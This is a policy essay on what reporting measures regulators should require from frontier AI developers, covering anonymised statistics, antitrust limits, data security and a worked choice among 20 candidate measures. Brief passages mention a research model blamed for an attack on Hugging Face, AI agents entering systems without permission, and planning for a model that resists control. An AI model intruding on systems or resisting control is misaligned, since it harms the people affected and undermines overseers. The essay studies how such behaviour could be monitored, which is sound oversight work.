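Statistical offices that publish business data have rules to stop readers from working out a single company's figures. One rule is to withhold a total if fewer than a minimum number of companies, often three, contributed to it. This isn't enough if one company is much larger than the rest. Suppose five developers report 40, 5, 1, 0 and 0 incidents, and the total of 46 is published. The developer that reported 5 can subtract its own figure and learn that the largest reporter had at most 41, which is within 3 percent of the true number.

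A *dominance rule* withholds any total if the largest one or two respondents contribute more than a set share of it. The largest developer here contributes 87 percent, so a limit of 75 percent would block publication. The related *p-percent rule* blocks a total if the second-largest respondent could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within *p* percent. With *p* set at 10, it would also block this total.

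California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The first report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, but sets no minimum number of reporters for publishing a total. A total of zero would reveal that no company had reported an incident. If the total were one, the company that reported the incident would know that its rivals had reported none, and the press might soon guess which company it was.

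Randomly changing the figures, another method statisticians use, wouldn't help much. To hide whether one developer had no incidents or three, the office would have to change the total by about three, which may be as large as the total.

A longer list makes anonymity even harder. Suppose the regulator publishes a row of yes-or-no answers for each of five developers, without names, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If a reader already knows *k* of one company's answers from its website, the chance that no other row matches them is (1 − 1/2ᵏ)⁴. That is 59 percent with three known answers, 88 percent with five, and over 99 percent with ten. Once the reader finds the row, they can see the company's other answers. Real answers are less random, so the reader might need to know a few more. Kolt and colleagues make the same point about written reports, where the tests described may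 show which company ran them. They would hide names from other developers and outside experts but not from suitable government bodies.

### When rivals exchange data

Competition law adds another limit, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less even without an agreement. In 1996 guidance for health care companies, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data that met certain conditions. A third party had to collect the data through a survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, none with more than 25 percent of the weighted total, and it had to be impossible to identify any single contributor's figures.

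Companies in other industries relied on these conditions too. Five AI developers could have met them only if they were nearly equal in size, because their market shares would average 20 percent. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the Commission followed in July, so no number of contributors now guarantees that an exchange is safe from antitrust challenge. American courts look at how concentrated the market is and how recent, specific and public the data are. A private exchange of current figures among a few large developers would do poorly on all of these.

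European law can restrict competitors from sharing data even when the data aren't prices. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an exchange that let tractor makers see each other's sales in Britain, where four companies held most of the market. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998.

Safety data are usually less useful for collusion than prices or sales. A description of a flaw and its fix helps rivals protect their users, but launch dates, planned training runs and unreleased capabilities could help them decide how hard to compete. A company that reports to a government because the law requires it isn't making an agreement with its rivals. The legal risk arises mainly when companies send their reports to each other, or when an official passes them on in too much detail. The official can reduce that risk by warning every developer about a flaw without saying which company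 found it or when that company's next model is due.

Legislators can also exempt the sharing of safety information from antitrust law. Congress did this for companies sharing information about cyber threats with each other in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, originally for ten years. An AI version would need to define safety information carefully, or it would protect conversations that antitrust law should still cover.

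### Who checks the regulator

Keeping more of the reports confidential makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. An official might leave a warning unread, misunderstand it, or go easy on a company that employs many people in her state.

Publishing the reports later would answer much of this objection. The US Federal Reserve waits about two years before naming the banks that take short-term loans from its discount window. In AI, most trade secrets would be out of date after two years, and companies would have had time to fix their weaknesses. The delay would not make weapons-related results safe to publish, and evidence that the regulator had ignored a danger might come too late to prevent the harm.

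Summaries are quicker but weaker, since a regulator who writes them can leave out her own mistakes. It would be more useful to require her to publish facts about her own work, such as how many reports she received, how many she read within a week, and how often she asked for more information. CIRCIA includes a small version of this requirement, under which CISA must publish how many times it has requested information about unreported incidents and how many subpoenas it has issued.

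Independent researchers could read the reports. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data from very large online platforms. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. In AI, it would be hard to find enough people who understand the reports and have no ties to any developer. Researchers would also need to choose their own questions, or the regulator could steer them away from its own failures. A legislature's auditors could also read the confidential files and compare them with what the regulator did in response.

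Employees provide a different kind of check, because they may know that a report is false when nobody outside the company could. In California, a developer may not stop staff who manage the risk of critical incidents from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or about a violation of the law. But this rule protects staff when they go to the authorities, so it does little if the authorities are the problem.

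### A store worth stealing

An office that collects reports of every developer's weaknesses becomes a target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system holding security plans and vulnerability assessments that federal rules had required chemical plants to file. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen them.

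Each extra recipient of sensitive reports adds to the risk of a break-in. Suppose, for illustration, that three state offices and the European AI Office hold copies of the same reports, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in is then about 8 percent in a year and 33 percent over five years. Regulators can reduce this risk by sharing one secure store.

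CIRCIA requires reports to be stored under at least the federal security standard for systems where a breach would do moderate damage. SB 53 requires "all necessary precautions" for internal-use reports but specifies no standard. Even the federal standard may be too low for the most dangerous material, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard.

A regulator can also avoid holding such material. An official could read it at the developer's office and take away only her conclusions and a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. In a later dispute, she could use the code to check whether the company had handed over the same file. She would still depend on the company to keep the file, and she couldn't search several companies' files for a pattern that none of them had noticed.

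## Ways to set the number for AI developers

After deciding who will read the reports, a regulator still has to choose what form they take. She can require a short list from every developer, a long list from every developer, a short list plus extra reports after certain events, or a prose account with a few fixed entries. Researchers and officials have proposed versions of all four, but they seem to have chosen their numbers by judgment, without testing how many questions a company can answer accurately.

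### A short list for everyone

With a short list, officials can define every measure precisely and an auditor has time to check every answer. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach. National governments would keep a database of the most capable AI models, and developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. Officials would require only information they need for a stated purpose, most of which developers already have. The registry would not require licences or tests.

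This "minimal" registry could be almost as long as California's list of 26 items. It covers 11 kinds of information, such as the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its security and the results of any tests. The basic company and model details have eight entries, and the suggested outline for test results has seven. If each of the other nine kinds needs only one entry, the total is 24. Another 12 company details, such as revenue and insurance, would be optional.

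Unlike the state laws, the registry would include real quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power. These would help an official decide which developers to watch because they roughly indicate how capable a model is, though not whether its safeguards work.

Registration only at public release would also have missed the research model that OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face attack. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before its release and think governments should eventually get information during development. They left this out of their proposal because it would require much more work from both governments and developers.

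One promising way to reduce the work of reporting repeated releases is to let a developer group similar models into a family. The developer would file a full report only when a new version was well beyond the earlier ones, for example 20 percent larger, and would report just the names of other versions. Suppose a large developer in California releases twelve models in a year, and only three are large enough advances to need a full report. At 11 items per full report, it would report 42 items (33 for the three full reports, plus nine names) instead of 132.

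A developer could exploit this rule if officials compared each version only with the one before. Four successive increases of 19 percent would double a model's size without a full entry. Officials could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry.

### A long list for everyone

The best-known long list is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The 13 companies scored 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

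The case for a long list is that nobody knows in advance which answer will matter, and companies tend not to volunteer the awkward ones. They disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to change much of this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, perhaps because a very low score would embarrass them but a high one would bring little benefit.

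IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every item on a long list. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google, came second and third, so a small company can answer most of the items too. But none of these three is among the companies most often named as subject to the frontier laws, and they may have less to lose by being open.

Wan and colleagues hope the index will support disclosure laws, but they didn't write it as a law. It measures openness rather than safety, so a company can get the point for disclosing its risk thresholds no matter how high they are. Only about a quarter of the indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability. Others cover subjects such as water use and the pay of people who produce training data, which matter to many readers but which an official responsible for catastrophic risk would rarely use.

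A long list also takes a lot of work to check. Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators required 1,300 judgments, and the whole edition took the team a year. The team had to collect the information itself for six of the companies. AI agents helped with the search, but a person reviewed everything they found. A regulator could avoid the search by requiring companies to supply the answers, but it would still have to read them.

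### A short list plus reports when something happens

Requiring some reports only after an incident limits filings from companies that have few incidents, while still making a company explain a serious one fully. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. In those industries, reporting is generally compulsory for severe harm and voluntary for near misses. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a prompt first notice that the company can amend as it learns more.

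In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also recommend compulsory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary ones for the rest. They warn that a broad or vague duty to report could overwhelm officials with poor data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mixture.

Others disagree about how much reporting should be compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. According to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears that very broad disclosure duties would burden developers, produce information of little value and expose companies to lawsuits. Google and Anthropic have endorsed "risk-based" regulation, a description that could fit all four designs. Gailmard and colleagues note that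 it is unclear what such regulation would mean in practice.

Voluntary reporting has worked well in American aviation. Since 1975, airline staff and others have sent more than two million reports to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard and already withhold technical details, so Wei and Heim doubt the aviation model would suit them.

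Compulsory reporting can change behaviour, but only if the definition of what must be reported has no easy loopholes. Wei and Heim cite research on laws that made American companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent. An AI law that exempted everything that happens during testing would have a similar loophole, and wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

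Near misses pose a different problem because there may be so many. One estimate from health care is that they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, a developer with one harmful event a year could have more than one near miss every working day. Requiring a full report on each would be excessive, but the developer could report a quarterly count and describe the few it learned from.

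A regulator who wants honest counts should be careful about punishing high ones. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report mistakes to someone who can fine them. They suggest a separate system for each. With only a few developers, it might be enough to penalise false or missing counts but not high ones.

### Prose with a few fixed entries

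A reporting form can combine prose, which can cover unforeseen events, with a few fixed entries, which make the reports easier to sort. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has designed a form like this for AI incidents. It cut 88 possible criteria to 29 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources it examined, and 19 that filled gaps. According to the OECD, feedback from policymakers and AI experts also influenced the choice.

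Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system was related to it;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

The title, description and supporting material have no fixed answers. For severity and harm, the person filing chooses from a list, which makes reports from different countries easier to compare.

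The incident date, the AI system's name and its developer are all optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can use, since a member of the public may not know which model was involved. But an official couldn't use the mandatory entries alone to reliably count each developer's incidents in a given quarter.

The framework lets national authorities make more criteria mandatory. If developers had to file the reports, the entry for the submitter would already identify the company. Adding the date and the system's name would be enough, bringing the total to nine mandatory criteria.

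A legislator could use the same design for regular reports. McKernon and colleagues propose a similar one for safety tests, in which companies could choose their own tests, at least for now, but would have to describe the methods and results. This suits a field that doesn't yet have good tests, but it makes the results hard to compare.

### Small companies, several governments and old measures

The designs also differ in how well they cope with change and with different kinds of developer.

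| Design | A danger nobody foresaw | A small developer | Several governments | Keeping it up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | Missed | Little work | Easy to share if definitions match | Few definitions to maintain |
| Long list | Missed unless an item happens to fit | High fixed cost | Much duplication | Many definitions to maintain |
| Short list plus triggered reports | Reported if the company notices an event | Little work in a quiet year | Deadlines and definitions can conflict | Definitions of events need review too |
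| Prose with fixed entries | Reported if the writer thinks it matters | Mostly writing and legal advice | One text can serve several offices | Ages slowly |

A small developer can still train a dangerous model, so exempting it from all reporting would be risky. It could be required to submit only incident reports and one regular measure, such as the computing power used for its largest model. An official could then see when the company had become important enough to report the other measures.

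Duplication can become much worse than it is among the three state AI laws. Wei and Heim report that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard runs a better system for events such as chemical spills and railway accidents. Its National Response Center takes each report and passes it to the agencies responsible. California, New York and Illinois could set up a similar shared office for AI incidents and keep their separate powers to investigate. McKernon and colleagues also suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations, so that a developer could register once.

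Any list of measures needs regular review, and McKernon and colleagues suggest doing this every year or two. But revising a list can make scores hard to compare over time. The transparency index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the indicators also changed and new companies were added. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that the revision made several indicators stricter. Some companies did become less open, such as AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use. It is impossible to tell from the averages alone how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less and how much from changes to the index.

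Regulators could avoid this problem by collecting both the old and new versions of a measure for a year. They could also give each measure an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they can name a decision in which they used it. Expiry dates would work well for measures that are reported regularly, but badly for reports of rare disasters. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights might go unused for ten years and still be worth keeping.

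### What automatic collection could change

Developers' systems already log much of what their models do, and software could turn some of these logs into measures. This would save the most work on measures that a company has to report often. OpenAI's expensive search of its old records suggests that labeling unusual events as they happen is better than looking for them later.

An automatic count can be badly wrong when the event is rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions in a quarter, and in 100 of them an agent enters a system without permission. The company's monitoring software catches 90 of the 100, but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other actions, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. The automatic count would be about 1,090, with only about 8 percent of them real intrusions. Somebody would have to check the flagged cases before the count could be used.

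The company also controls the monitoring software. If it makes the monitor less sensitive, the count will fall even though the agents behave as before. A regulator who relies on automatic counts therefore needs to know when the company changes its monitoring, and an auditor needs to test the monitoring with staged events. Automation would make measures easier to collect but would do little to reduce the work of defining and checking them, so a regulator might still be wise to keep the list of required measures short.

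### Choosing from 20 candidates

The following selection illustrates how a regulator could choose and is not a recommended list. In this example, she works for a state office that receives confidential reports from five large developers. She can send inspectors and warn other companies, but her office isn't secure enough to store instructions for making weapons or defeating safeguards.

She starts with 20 candidates, taken from existing laws and proposals and from what the Hugging Face attack revealed. For each one, she considers which decision it would inform, whether the company already has a record of it, whether answers would be comparable, how easily a company could game it, and what harm a leak would do. Two of these tests resemble those used in cancer audits, where leaks were less of a concern.

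A candidate enters the core set if it informs a decision every quarter and all five companies can answer it in the same form. If it matters only after an incident or when a new model appears, it becomes a triggered report. If it is useful but she can't yet define a common form for it, it stays narrative. She drops the rest.

| Candidate | Decision it informs | Record exists? | Comparable? | Easy to game? | Harm if leaked | Result |
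|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the most capable model, released or not | Whom to watch | Yes | Yes | No | Some | Core |
| Share of internal agent activity under full monitoring | Whether to inspect | Partly | With a definition | Somewhat | Some | Core |
| Times a model entered a system without permission | Whether to inspect or warn others | Partly | With a definition | Yes, by not looking | Some | Core |
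| Days of full access for outside evaluators | Whether to send government testers | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Little | Core |
| Number of staff able to copy the model's weights | Whether to send a security inspector | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Some | Core |
| Score on a common hacking test | Which safeguards a new model needs | No | If all run it alike | Somewhat | Little | Triggered |
| Score on a common test of weapons knowledge | Which safeguards a new model needs | No | If all run it alike | Somewhat | Little | Triggered |
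| Refusals of harmful requests | Whether safeguards work | No | If all run one test | Yes, by refusing everything | Little | Triggered |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Whether the model refuses too much | No | If all run one test | Yes, by answering everything | Little | Triggered |
| First notice of a serious incident | Whom to warn | Once it happens | Partly | Yes, by silence | Great until fixed | Triggered |
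| Causes of a serious incident | What other companies should fix | No | No | Somewhat | Great until fixed | Triggered |
| Human review of changes to training | Whether people still control the research | Partly | No | Yes, by cursory review | Some | Narrative |
| Plan for a model that resists control | Whether the company is prepared | Yes | No | Yes, by good writing | Some | Narrative |
| New dangers the company has noticed | Which measures to add | No | No | Yes, by silence | Some | Narrative |
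| Number of parameters | Whom to watch | Yes | Partly | No | Some | Dropped |
| Water used in training | None on safety | Partly | Yes | No | Little | Dropped |
| Quarterly total of serious incidents | Whether to inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes, by silence | Some | Dropped |
| Share of planned safety tests finished | Whether to question a release | Yes | No | Yes, by planning fewer | Little | Dropped |
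| Questions and answers from weapons tests | How dangerous a model is | Yes | No | Somewhat | Severe | Dropped |
| Methods for defeating safeguards | Whether safeguards work | Yes | No | Yes, by silence | Severe | Dropped |

She ends up with five core measures, six triggered reports and three narrative ones, and drops six candidates. She drops the number of parameters because computing power informs the same decision, and the quarterly total of incidents because she can count the notices herself. She keeps both the count of unauthorised entries and the monitoring share, and both refusal tests, because either measure in a pair would mislead without the other.

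The core set needs about seven data fields, because the monitoring share takes two numbers and the figure for computing power needs the name of the model. If narrative reports were due annually, a developer that had no serious incidents and released three models in a year would give 20 core answers, 12 test results and three narrative answers, or 35 in all. The same developer answers 47 items under California's law. The 35 answers could easily be more work, though, because the developer would have to run four common tests on each new model, and somebody would have to design those tests first.

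She would also have to define some terms. If one agent tries a thousand passwords in a night and gets into three systems, the company could count one event, three or a thousand. Counting the systems entered seems most sensible, but it matters more that all five companies count the same way.

### The same candidates with other readers

The count changes if the reports go to someone other than her office. If the public can read them, she has to remove the number of staff who can copy the weights, which might interest thieves, and the computing power behind unreleased models, which would interest rivals. She also has to remove the list of new dangers, because it could give attackers ideas. She can publish incident reports only after the company has fixed the weakness, which is too late for them to work as a warning. If the reports go to a specialist security body instead, she can restore the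 two candidates that were too dangerous for her own office to receive.

| Recipient | Core | Triggered | Narrative | Total required | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Confidential state office | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Specialist security body | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 4 |

The security body would see nearly twice as many items as the public, but the core set grows only from three to five. In Kolt and colleagues' examples, governments would likewise see nearly twice as many items as rival developers. The exact figures depend on which 20 candidates the regulator started with, and another regulator could reasonably disagree about several of them.

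She could also keep the same recipient and accept only measures for which companies already have complete records, which is close to what McKernon and colleagues recommend. This would save developers a lot of work. The core set would again fall from five measures to three, but it would lose the monitoring share and the count of unauthorised entries, the two that might have given an early warning of the attack on Hugging Face.
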